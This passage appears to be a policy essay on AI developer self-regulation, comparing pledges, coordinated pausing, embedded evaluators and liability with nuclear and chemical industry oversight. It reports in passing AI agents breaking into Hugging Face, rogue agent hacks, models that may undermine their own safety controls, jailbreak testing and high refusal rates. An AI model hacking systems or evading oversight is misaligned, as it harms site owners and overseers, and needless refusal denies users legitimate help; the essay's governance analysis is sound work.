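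Developers that agree to share safety findings are more tempted to withhold some than others. If developer A finds a jailbreak that also works on developer B's model, A loses little by warning B and can hope that B will return the favour. If A discovers that its unreleased model can design a toxin, warning B would reveal how strong A's next product is. A has more reason to withhold the second kind of finding, which is also the kind that matters most for a shared safety standard.

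Eleven months later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to write guidance and build test data for prompts with both harmless and dangerous uses. The Forum planned to try sharing with developers outside its membership. The update did not report how much or how quickly anyone had shared, or whether any member had received information without sharing any. Felstead had earlier found very few public details of how the sharing worked.

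In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also began using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese companies that copy their models by training on the models' answers, according to *Frontier Model Forum*, an online article that relays Bloomberg's reporting. Copying costs all three companies money, so none gains by withholding these methods from the others.

A member that withholds a warning is unlikely to be caught, because the others would have to know what it knew. If they did find out, they could stop sharing with it. But the agreement does not require anyone to run a test or delay a release, so A and B could comply fully and still skip the two-month test.

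### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and both published the results in August. The tests mainly covered alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Each company loosened some of its safeguards so the other could see how the underlying model behaved.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini and found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models in most respects, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely to help simulated users with harmful projects such as making drugs or weapons. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found that they followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions meant to provoke false statements, the Claude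 models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

A rival is in some ways a good inspector, because it has the skills and does not depend on the other company for fees. But it also has conflicts of interest. It gains customers if the other company's model looks bad, and it may go easy on a company that is about to publish a report on the rival's models. In this case both companies published findings unflattering to themselves, which counts in favour of the exercise.

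But the tests covered models already on sale. They could not show whether either company had cut a test short before release, and neither company could delay the other's next model. Neither was obliged to repeat the tests, and either could easily withdraw access. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms of service, though it said it would still allow safety testing.

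### Promises that depend on what rivals do

In the table of payoffs, A gets 0 if it tests and B does not, so A may want to make its safety promise conditional on B being safe too. OpenAI added such a condition to its safety policy in April 2025. Under the policy, OpenAI might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, and it would announce the decision.

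In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. It argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused while others carried on.

Making a promise conditional can strengthen it as well as weaken it. Suppose A promises to run the test if B does, and A can see what B has done before choosing. B then gets 3 by testing and 1 by skipping, since A would skip too, so B tests. If A notices a skipped test only with probability p, B's expected payoff from skipping is 5 − 4p, and B tests as long as p is at least 0.5. False alarms raise the detection rate A needs. If A wrongly concludes with probability f that B has skipped a test, B's expected payoff from testing falls to 3 − 3f, and the condition for B to test becomes 4p − 3f ≥ 2. With a 20% false alarm rate, A must catch at least 65% of skipped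 tests.

Unlike A's offer, OpenAI's clause does not commit OpenAI to any response. OpenAI "may" relax its rules, so B cannot count on a reward for being careful or know what will happen if it is careless. The clause could also let one reckless developer, C, lower the standard for everyone, if A relaxed its rules in response to C and B then relaxed its own in response to A. OpenAI must at least announce that it is relaxing its rules, so outsiders would know.

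Anthropic's revision points to a more general weakness. A company that writes its own safety policy can loosen the policy instead of violating it. Because the change is public, there is no hidden violation to detect, and critics can object to the lower standard but can't accuse the company of breaking its policy.

### Coordinated pausing

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that one developer's bad test result should make all of them stop. Both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Their scheme has five steps:

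1. The developer or an outside body tests each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, holds back its release and does the same with similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models. The news can come from the developer, from a public announcement or from a third party such as a shared auditor.
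4. The developer locks down the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds.

Suppose A's new model gives real help with a biological weapon. If A alone had to stop, B would take its customers, and A would be tempted to run a weaker test or bury the result. The scheme's main attraction is that B must stop too, so A loses much less by being honest. But the scheme also creates a new temptation, because a developer that has fallen behind could welcome a failed test that halts the leader.

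B will probably object that its model is not "similar" to A's. Alaga and Schuett leave open how to define similarity and how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause. They want a very high threshold because a pause is so intrusive, but not so high that dangerous models fall below it.

False alarms are more disruptive when every developer must respond to them. If five developers each test four models a year, and a test wrongly fails a safe model 2% of the time, a developer that pauses only for its own results has about an 8% chance of a needless pause each year. Under the coordinated scheme, there is about a 33% chance that all five will pause needlessly.

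Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ most in how a breach would come to light and what it would cost:

| Version | Likeliest way to discover a breach | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary, under public pressure** | A whistleblower or a leak | Damage to reputation |
| **Agreement among developers** | A whistleblower, or a third party with a right to inspect | A claim for breach of contract, if the agreement is legally binding |
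| **One auditor for several developers** | The auditor, which runs the tests itself | A claim under the audit contract |
| **Legal duty to test and pause** | A regulator | Fines and other penalties |

In the first two versions, B has to rely on A to report its own failed test. The shared auditor sees the result directly and can tell B to stop without revealing how A's model works. The auditor could still miss a model that a developer never submitted, and only the legal version can bind a newcomer that declines to sign. Alaga and Schuett regard antitrust law as the main obstacle to the scheme and suggest that a third party might reduce the problem.

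*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, September 2026) reported that Anthropic had stopped some of its training on its own after a series of incidents with AI agents. No agreement required OpenAI or any other developer to do the same.

### The pledges of September 2026

The pause followed a summer in which the leading developers talked increasingly of restraint. More than 1,200 employees signed the July statement on pacing AI development, and Fortune named Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published proposals for regulating frontier AI within five weeks of one another. But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) judged that no company could risk slowing down alone.

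Also in July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 12 September, Amodei published a three-step plan, citing this incident and the growing use of AI to build better AI as his reasons. First, every frontier developer would give outside evaluators continuing access similar to what its own employees have. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

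Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second would need government help, and Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. He also wrote that pacing meant taking long enough to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, not halting training.

Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would do the same on evaluators. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces his post, in which he agreed that the industry needed to pace itself but made no promise about speed. Constantin reported that Musk's whole response was "Dario is right", which did not commit xAI to anything.

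On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary accord on "Super Intelligence" at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that they agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* listed Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia at the meeting and reported that the White House was considering whether to give the terms legal force. The accord included companies that had made no pledge about evaluators, but its terms fell short of employee-like access and did not carry out Amodei's second step.

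Developers have made the most progress on the first step. Anthropic gave its evaluators access in October, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organisations on 16 November.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Who** | Six people from METR; SecureBio and Accenture also work as evaluators | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| **How long** | Continuing | Four months for Apollo Research, six weeks for Transluce |
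| **Talking to staff** | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with employees OpenAI has not approved in advance |
| **Publishing** | No veto, but Anthropic can redact some categories of information | Apollo Research may explain the limits of its work publicly |

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. OpenAI's pilot is an advance because it starts earlier. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a six-person Apollo team will look for models that try to undermine their own safety training or controls, both during training and while OpenAI uses them internally.

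The pilot is not what Altman promised, however. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. With two promises to choose from, OpenAI judged the pilot by the easier one. It presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord, a claim Mowshowitz found plausible, and did not mention the September pledge.

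Anthropic has come closer to meeting its pledge, though one part of it is still uncertain. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that evaluators would be able to publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Under the October terms, Anthropic cannot veto a report but can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR's heavily redacted study, published in November, began in August, before the pledge, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information from it. A report produced entirely under the October terms would be a fairer test of them.

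Outsiders detected OpenAI's shortfall within two days, mainly because OpenAI had let its assessors describe the restrictions on their work. The study of the White House commitments took far longer, appearing two years after the first companies signed. The immediate consequence for OpenAI was criticism in the press. It kept the pilot's terms but promised to improve them later.

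## Self-regulation in nuclear power and chemicals

The promises AI developers have made to each other are too recent to show whether an industry can police itself for decades. Two older industries began regulating themselves after disasters. American nuclear utilities created an inspection body in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American chemical manufacturers adopted a code of conduct ten years later, partly because a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984. The nuclear body inspected and graded plants with a regulator's backing, while the chemical code relied on companies to assess themselves for its first fifteen years or so.

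### How nuclear utilities inspect each other

After part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, in addition to strict government rules. Two months later the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit whose board is mostly utility chief executives. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) uses more than a hundred interviews to describe how bad safety practices were before the accident and how INPO changed them.

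The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. Each inspection team had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks at the plant, and another week or two reviewing its findings. It also watched the operators respond to simulated emergencies. The utility then had to set out how it would fix each problem, and INPO followed up most closely at the weakest plants.

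INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. It kept the grades from the public and passed on useful lessons to other plants without naming the site. But once a year its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. About 40% of sites got a 1, 40% to 50% got a 2, and 10% to 15% got a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain the grade to the others on the spot. A plant that got a 5 had to shut down, and INPO had last given a 5 in the late 1980s. "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," one executive said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

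A poor grade brought a financial penalty as well as embarrassment. INPO's president, Jim Ellis, told the commission that a plant's grade affected what it paid the industry's mutual insurer, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Devanney, a blogger who thinks INPO far more competent than the federal regulator, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, which, if true, makes membership effectively mandatory.

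Ellis said that INPO, in its first 15 years, persuaded some companies to shut a plant or delay opening one until they had dealt with a safety problem. If a company refused, INPO could go to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) quotes Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". It reports that INPO had twice given the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

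### How much credit INPO deserves

According to Ellis's figures, a typical American reactor produced about 63% of its maximum annual output in the 1980s and about 91% by 2010. The average reactor went from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none. Workers' routine exposure to radiation fell by a factor of six.

These are large improvements, but it is hard to say how much INPO contributed to them. Every utility with a nuclear plant joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also reformed its own rules after the accident, and *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* credits those reforms with helping to make the industry safer. In the late 1990s, many states opened electricity generation to competition, which gave owners another reason to keep their reactors running. The best evidence specific to INPO is a 1998 Massachusetts Institute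 of Technology study, described in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). The study modelled INPO's effects and concluded that it had reduced unexpected shutdowns and increased the time plants spent at full power.

The watchdog group POGO, in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, accused the NRC of letting significant safety problems fester for nearly twenty years. If POGO was right, the NRC deserves less of the credit for the improvement, but the plants may also have been less safe than Ellis's figures suggest.

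The lack of another accident on the scale of Three Mile Island is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. About 100 reactors running for 47 years amount to 4,700 reactor-years. If the chance of a serious accident were 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the industry would have had a 63% chance of avoiding one. At 1 in 100,000, that chance would have been 95%. The record therefore can't reliably distinguish a safe industry from one ten times as dangerous. The fall in shutdowns and radiation exposure is better evidence, because both are common enough to measure. It suggests that INPO and the NRC were effective together, but it doesn't show that INPO would have been effective without the NRC.

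INPO also had the advantage that reactor owners could save money by doing what it asked, because many of the habits that make a reactor safer also keep it running. Camacho quotes an INPO executive who puts the cost of recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown at roughly $10 million, so seven shutdowns a year at one reactor would cost its owner $70 million.

### Responsible Care and adverse selection

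Canadian chemical companies launched Responsible Care in 1985. The Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council), the main American trade body, adopted it in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, and most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another.

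Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed practices but set no performance targets; the pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but King and Lenox found that it had never done so.

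A scheme like this is open to adverse selection, meaning that the worst performers tend to join if it does not screen them out. Suppose membership is worth $5 million a year to any company because outsiders cannot tell members apart. Following the code would cost a clean company $2 million a year and a dirty one $8 million. The clean company joins and gains $3 million. If nobody checks compliance, the dirty company joins, ignores the code and gains $5 million.

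The power to expel members does not solve this problem by itself. If inspectors catch the dirty company with probability p and the association then expels it, the company still expects to gain $5(1 − p) million from joining, which is above zero unless detection is certain. To keep it out, expulsion must also impose a loss of $D million, with pD at least 5(1 − p). If inspectors catch half of all cheats, that loss must be at least $5 million. A utility that lost its insurance would suffer a loss like that, whereas a company expelled from Responsible Care would mainly lose the right to use its logo.

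### What the studies of pollution and accidents found

King and Lenox tested whether this had happened. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Responsible Care had 130 members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. For each plant, King and Lenox added up its releases of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity, and compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of the same size and line of business.

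Companies with dirtier plants than expected were more likely to be members. So were larger and better-known companies, which had more to lose from the industry's bad name. Membership did not seem to make the dirty companies cleaner. Each year, members improved on the measure by roughly 0.045 standard deviations among similar plants less than comparable non-members did. Emissions fell across the industry, but after 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and only about 2 for members.

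The evidence that members did worse is inconclusive. When King and Lenox controlled for every lasting difference between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because that test relies on the companies that joined or left during the period. But none of their tests showed that Responsible Care had helped.

Companies that join may differ from others in ways that also affect their pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. In an example from an earlier version of their paper, the New Jersey authorities press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in the state, which makes it cheaper for Dow to meet the code and so more likely to join. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana also belongs to a member company, although nothing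 has changed in Louisiana.

The published study covers 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with statistically equivalent plants whose owners had not joined. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so membership offset almost four years of reductions. The method assumes that developing a cleaner process at one plant does not make it much cheaper to cut pollution at the company's other plants. If it does, the estimate could be wrong.

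The evidence on accidents is more favourable to Responsible Care. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants over the same years and finds that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. When members were matched with similar non-members, the estimate was 0.66. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but both methods found that membership reduced accidents.

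A likely explanation is that accidents hurt the company that has them. An explosion stops production, destroys equipment and injures staff, so a manager who learns how to prevent one has good reason to do it. Routine pollution, by contrast, mostly harms the neighbours. If this is right, a voluntary code can spread good methods that its members want anyway, but it does little to make them pay for other people's safety. An AI developer likewise has more reason to protect its model weights from theft than to spend two months testing for a danger to other people.

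### What outside certification changed

The association redesigned Responsible Care in 2002. By then, laws and regulations covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988. From 2005, members had to be certified by accredited outside auditors. They had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) explains that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals. The standard did not require plants to meet a specific emissions level.

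Certification had no measurable benefit. In the final version of their paper, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, before and after certification was introduced, and found no discernible average effect on members' emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied accidents at 1,136 plants in the same way and found no significant effect on their likelihood or severity. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, especially for accidents, which are rare.

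The auditors in the Gujarat experiment measured emissions for a regulator that could punish the plant, whereas the chemical auditors certified a management system. This difference may explain why the results for chemicals seem to conflict with those from Gujarat. The Illinois audits of AI developers' own frameworks are closer to the chemical audits.

Self-regulation can also weaken government oversight. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does voluntary self-regulation provide regulatory relief?*, found that members of Responsible Care received fewer planned inspections from the federal workplace safety agency than other companies. Planned inspections, unlike those that follow a complaint or accident, do not depend on a plant's current performance, so greater safety at the time does not explain the difference. Something similar may be happening in nuclear power. Camacho reports that the NRC's chair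 has justified a plan for fewer inspections partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture.

### Which of the conditions AI developers meet

| Condition | Nuclear utilities | Chemical companies | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared reputation** | Very strong | Strong, except near the plants | Partial |
| **Number of firms** | 26 in 2010 | About 1,500, with up to 160 members | A handful |
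| **Competition between members** | Little | Considerable | Intense |
| **Measurable performance** | Shutdowns, radiation doses, simulator tests | Published emissions | Some attack tests, but no settled measure of the gravest risks |
| **Cost of expulsion** | Probable loss of insurance | Loss of a logo | Loss of shared information |
| **Regulator able to act** | Yes, and INPO reports serious problems to it | Yes, but not for breaches of the code | Mostly improvised so far |

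The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* refers to nuclear executives' belief that a disaster at one plant could ruin them all. Their companies also shared the cost of a major accident under the Price-Anderson Act. But shared danger alone doesn't restrain a careless company. Suppose a shortcut saves one utility $5 million and adds a 0.1% chance of an accident that would cost each of the 26 utilities $1 billion. The utility's own expected loss is $1 million, so it takes the shortcut. The other 25 together expect to lose $25 million, which gives them a reason to watch the careless utility, but they still need a way to punish it.

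AI developers also suffer from each other's failures, but less than nuclear utilities do. Axios reported that fear of cyberattacks twice pushed the Trump administration into improvised regulation in the summer of 2026, first over models from Anthropic and then over one from OpenAI. This suggests that alarm about one company's models can lead to restrictions on another's. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios. But an AI developer's customers can switch to a competitor within a day, which a nuclear utility's customers couldn't do after an accident. If a scandal at developer A would cost developer B $1 billion in new regulation but bring it $1.2 billion in new business, B has no financial reason to hold A to shared safety standards.

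The small number of developers is an advantage, since five companies can watch each other more easily than 1,500 can. The offshore oil industry, with about 75 operators and more than 1,000 contractors, shows how hard it is to copy INPO on a larger scale. After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, the industry's lobbying group created a Center for Offshore Safety. The National Academies, in *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations*, urged the industry to make the centre independent and require every company working offshore to join. They also warned that the centre's link to a lobbying group raised doubts about its objectivity. INPO avoids this problem because it is not allowed to advocate for nuclear power.

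Competition is the greatest obstacle to an AI version of INPO. The utilities mostly served separate territories at regulated prices, so an engineer who spent two weeks inside another company's plant took no customers away by learning how it worked. But an AI engineer who inspected a rival's laboratory would learn what the rival's next model could do. The AI body would therefore need permanent inspectors who worked for none of the developers. It would lose the visiting engineers who made up a third of each INPO team and took new ideas home after every inspection. The heads of five rival developers could also face antitrust trouble if they used a private annual meeting to press the laggard to delay a product. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules limited the penalties that the chemical association could use.

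AI risk is also harder to measure. A typical reactor in the 1980s shut itself down seven times a year, and inspectors could learn something from each shutdown. AI testers can count successful attacks, but a grade for the risk that a model escapes human control would rest on opinion because, as Cotra describes, the methods for assessing that risk are unsettled. An executive could reasonably dispute a bad grade.

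Newcomers to the industry are now testing INPO. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors was in INPO's programme for suppliers. Of the other eight, Oklo, which Sam Altman supports, hoped to join in 2026, while an adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit. Most of these companies have never built a reactor, and some are years away from running one, so the others may still join. But their hesitation suggests that a shared reputation matters less to companies with little to lose. The same may be true in AI, where xAI has stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum.

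### Whether the nuclear model transfers

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Domestic safety regulation is one of the four areas they cover. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) studies aviation and nuclear power and concludes that voluntary programmes can play an important part in AI safety because developers have the expertise and the money. Most of its recommendations are for industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, but two are for national regulators. Reddy, writing about insurance and AI, emphasises the joint liability of nuclear operators, which gave each a financial stake in how safely the others ran their plants. A law could create a similar stake among AI developers, even though their reputations are less closely tied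 than those of nuclear operators.

Sceptics think industry bodies matter less than outside enforcement. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need explicit penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in the result. An essay in Lawfare argues that the Frontier Model Forum lacks statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. The essay proposes a body like the one that supervises American securities brokers, with binding rules that government can change.

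The National Commission admired INPO but called self-policing a supplement to government regulation, not a substitute for it. As one example, it cited electric utilities that had opposed regulation of toxic coal ash. They adopted a voluntary plan for managing the ash, and the Environmental Protection Agency held off on regulating it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. Utilities had voluntary schemes for both coal ash and reactors, but only the reactors had a regulator ready to shut them down.

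The optimists and sceptics disagree less than they seem to, since even the optimists address some of their advice to regulators. The stronger evidence supports the sceptics on what developers could achieve alone. If AI developers set up their own version of INPO and it gave developer A the worst grade, A could still release its model, because no insurer would have to drop A and no agency would have to read the report. The emergency suspensions in the FRONTIER Act are the nearest equivalent to the NRC's power over a dangerous plant. With such suspensions available, A would find it much harder to ignore a bad grade from other developers.

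## Liability and insurance as enforcement

A bad grade from an industry body matters to an AI developer only if it has consequences. Courts can order a careless developer to pay the people it has harmed, and insurers can charge riskier developers higher premiums before any harm occurs. Both can act before a legislature writes a detailed safety standard. But liability and insurance work worst for disasters that are rare, hard to price and too large for any company to pay for.

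### How liability makes a developer pay

In a tort suit, an injured person usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the company did not take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company pays even if it was careful. American courts already impose strict liability for keeping wild animals and blasting with dynamite. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that the law should treat frontier AI the same way.

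Suppose developer A's model has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm, and a safeguard costing $3 million a year would cut that chance to 0.5%. The safeguard would reduce expected harm from $10 million a year to $5 million. If A must pay for all the harm it causes, it saves an expected $5 million a year by spending $3 million, so it has reason to buy the safeguard even if no official knows it exists. Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) defends liability on these grounds against scholars who would use it mainly to fill gaps until regulation arrives.

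The saving shrinks if victims sometimes lose their cases or if the developer cannot pay them in full. It equals the chance that victims win, times the 0.5-point cut in risk, times the smaller of the harm and the developer's assets.

| Situation | What the safeguard saves the developer each year | Does it pay $3 million? |
|---|---|---|
| **Victims always win, and the developer can pay** | $5 million | Yes |
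| **Victims win half the time** | $2.5 million | No |
| **The developer has only $200 million** | $1 million | No |

Victims' claims may fail because they cannot trace the harm to one model, or because the harm emerges decades later, as it did with asbestos. Contracts limit other claims. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from a Washington research institute, quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which cap what a customer can recover at the fees it paid in the previous 12 months. A business that paid $100,000 in that period and lost $25 million could recover at most $100,000. The cap does not apply to copyright claims or to people who are not party to the contract.

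Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay for the harm it causes. Noema gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, so the developer would have no financial reason to care whether the toll might be even higher. Smaller disasters would ruin some companies but not others. Trout (2025) estimates in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that commercial insurers would cover one company for at most about $20 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay that sum, but start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not.

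Liability also does not cover some of the harm from racing. The Institute for Law and AI points out that if one laboratory's progress prompts the leading developers to hurry and take less care, a court could not sensibly hold that laboratory responsible for what the others do.

European law has not closed these gaps. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive now counts software and AI systems as products, but CSIS expects it to change little this decade, because the original directive produced few successful claims and the revision keeps most of the original's limits.

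### Punitive damages for harms that nobody could pay for

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making developers pay in advance for disasters whose damages could not be collected afterward. When an AI system causes an accident that came close to being much worse, the court would add punitive damages to the victims' compensation. The punitive damages would reflect the catastrophe that the same weakness might have caused. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* states that the aim is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

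In a simple version of the calculation, q is the yearly chance of the catastrophe, C is its cost and m is the yearly chance of a near miss that reaches court. The punitive award D has to satisfy m × D = q × C, so D = qC/m. Suppose A's model has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $100 million a year. If the yearly chance of a near miss that reaches court is 5%, A should pay $2 billion for each one on top of compensation.

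The award grows as near misses become rarer. If m is 0.5%, D is $20 billion, and the award itself may be more than A can pay. If the danger gives no warning, A never pays anything, and Weil accepts this limit.

Developers could also prevent the near misses without making the catastrophe less likely. A might train its model not to cause the small accidents that lead to lawsuits, halving its expected payments while the larger danger remained. Weil concedes this problem in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and proposes giving heavy weight to how much the catastrophic risk falls when developers reduce a given kind of accident. Courts would then award large punitive damages for an accident only if preventing it usually required fixing the underlying fault.

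Courts would struggle to apply this formula. If one expert put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 and another at 1 in 10,000, the award would be $2 billion or $20 billion, depending on which expert the court believed. American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be lawful. If the near miss had done $20 million of damage, a $2 billion award would be 100 times the compensation.

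Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in which Weil would propose combining punitive damages with strict liability and with insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

### When a safe harbour protects a weak standard

A safe harbour like the one Ball proposes shields a developer from lawsuits if it meets a standard. The standard then replaces the developer's own judgment about which precautions are worth their cost.

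Suppose meeting the standard blocks every lawsuit, but the standard requires only paperwork that costs $1 million a year and makes nobody safer. Without this safe harbour, A would buy the $3 million safeguard and expect to pay $5 million in damages, for a total of $8 million. With the safe harbour, A pays $1 million and has no reason to buy the safeguard, so the yearly chance of the accident stays at 1% instead of falling to 0.5%.

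Partial protection does less harm than full immunity. If meeting the same standard reduced damages by 30%, A would do best by completing the paperwork and buying the safeguard, at a total cost of $7.5 million. According to the essay in AI Frontiers, Connecticut's pilot offers similar partial protection, since certification would help a company in court without shielding it entirely. A legislature that doubts the quality of a standard should therefore prefer modest protection to full immunity.

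Negligence law can protect companies with weak safety practices even without a safe harbour. In theory, a court asks whether a precaution was worth its cost, but Trout writes that in practice it mostly compares the company's conduct with the best practice in its industry. If two developers both skip a test, each can point to the other as evidence that skipping it was reasonable. A published standard that requires the test would weaken that defence.

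### How an insurer can regulate a developer

Insurers try to limit moral hazard, the carelessness that insurance can encourage, because they pay for developers' mistakes. The Institute for Law and AI explains that once an insurer has sold a policy, it keeps whatever it saves by preventing accidents, and that lower risks also let it offer cheaper premiums and win customers. Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation* adds that government regulators, by contrast, are not paid for performance.

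Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* identifies seven ways liability insurers regulate their customers, including pricing by risk, choosing whom to cover, writing conditions into contracts and helping to prevent losses. Insurers have long regulated their customers. According to Trout, Dattani and Kvist's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Benjamin Franklin's Philadelphia Contributionship, an insurer founded in 1752, encouraged its members to build in brick.

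If an insurer covers the whole of A's possible $1 billion loss and adds nothing for expenses or profit, the fair premium is $10 million a year. The safeguard halves the chance of the loss, which cuts the premium to $5 million. A buys the safeguard if it costs less than the $5 million a year it saves. At $3 million a year, A gains $2 million. At $6 million, A does not buy it, and the insurer has no reason to insist.

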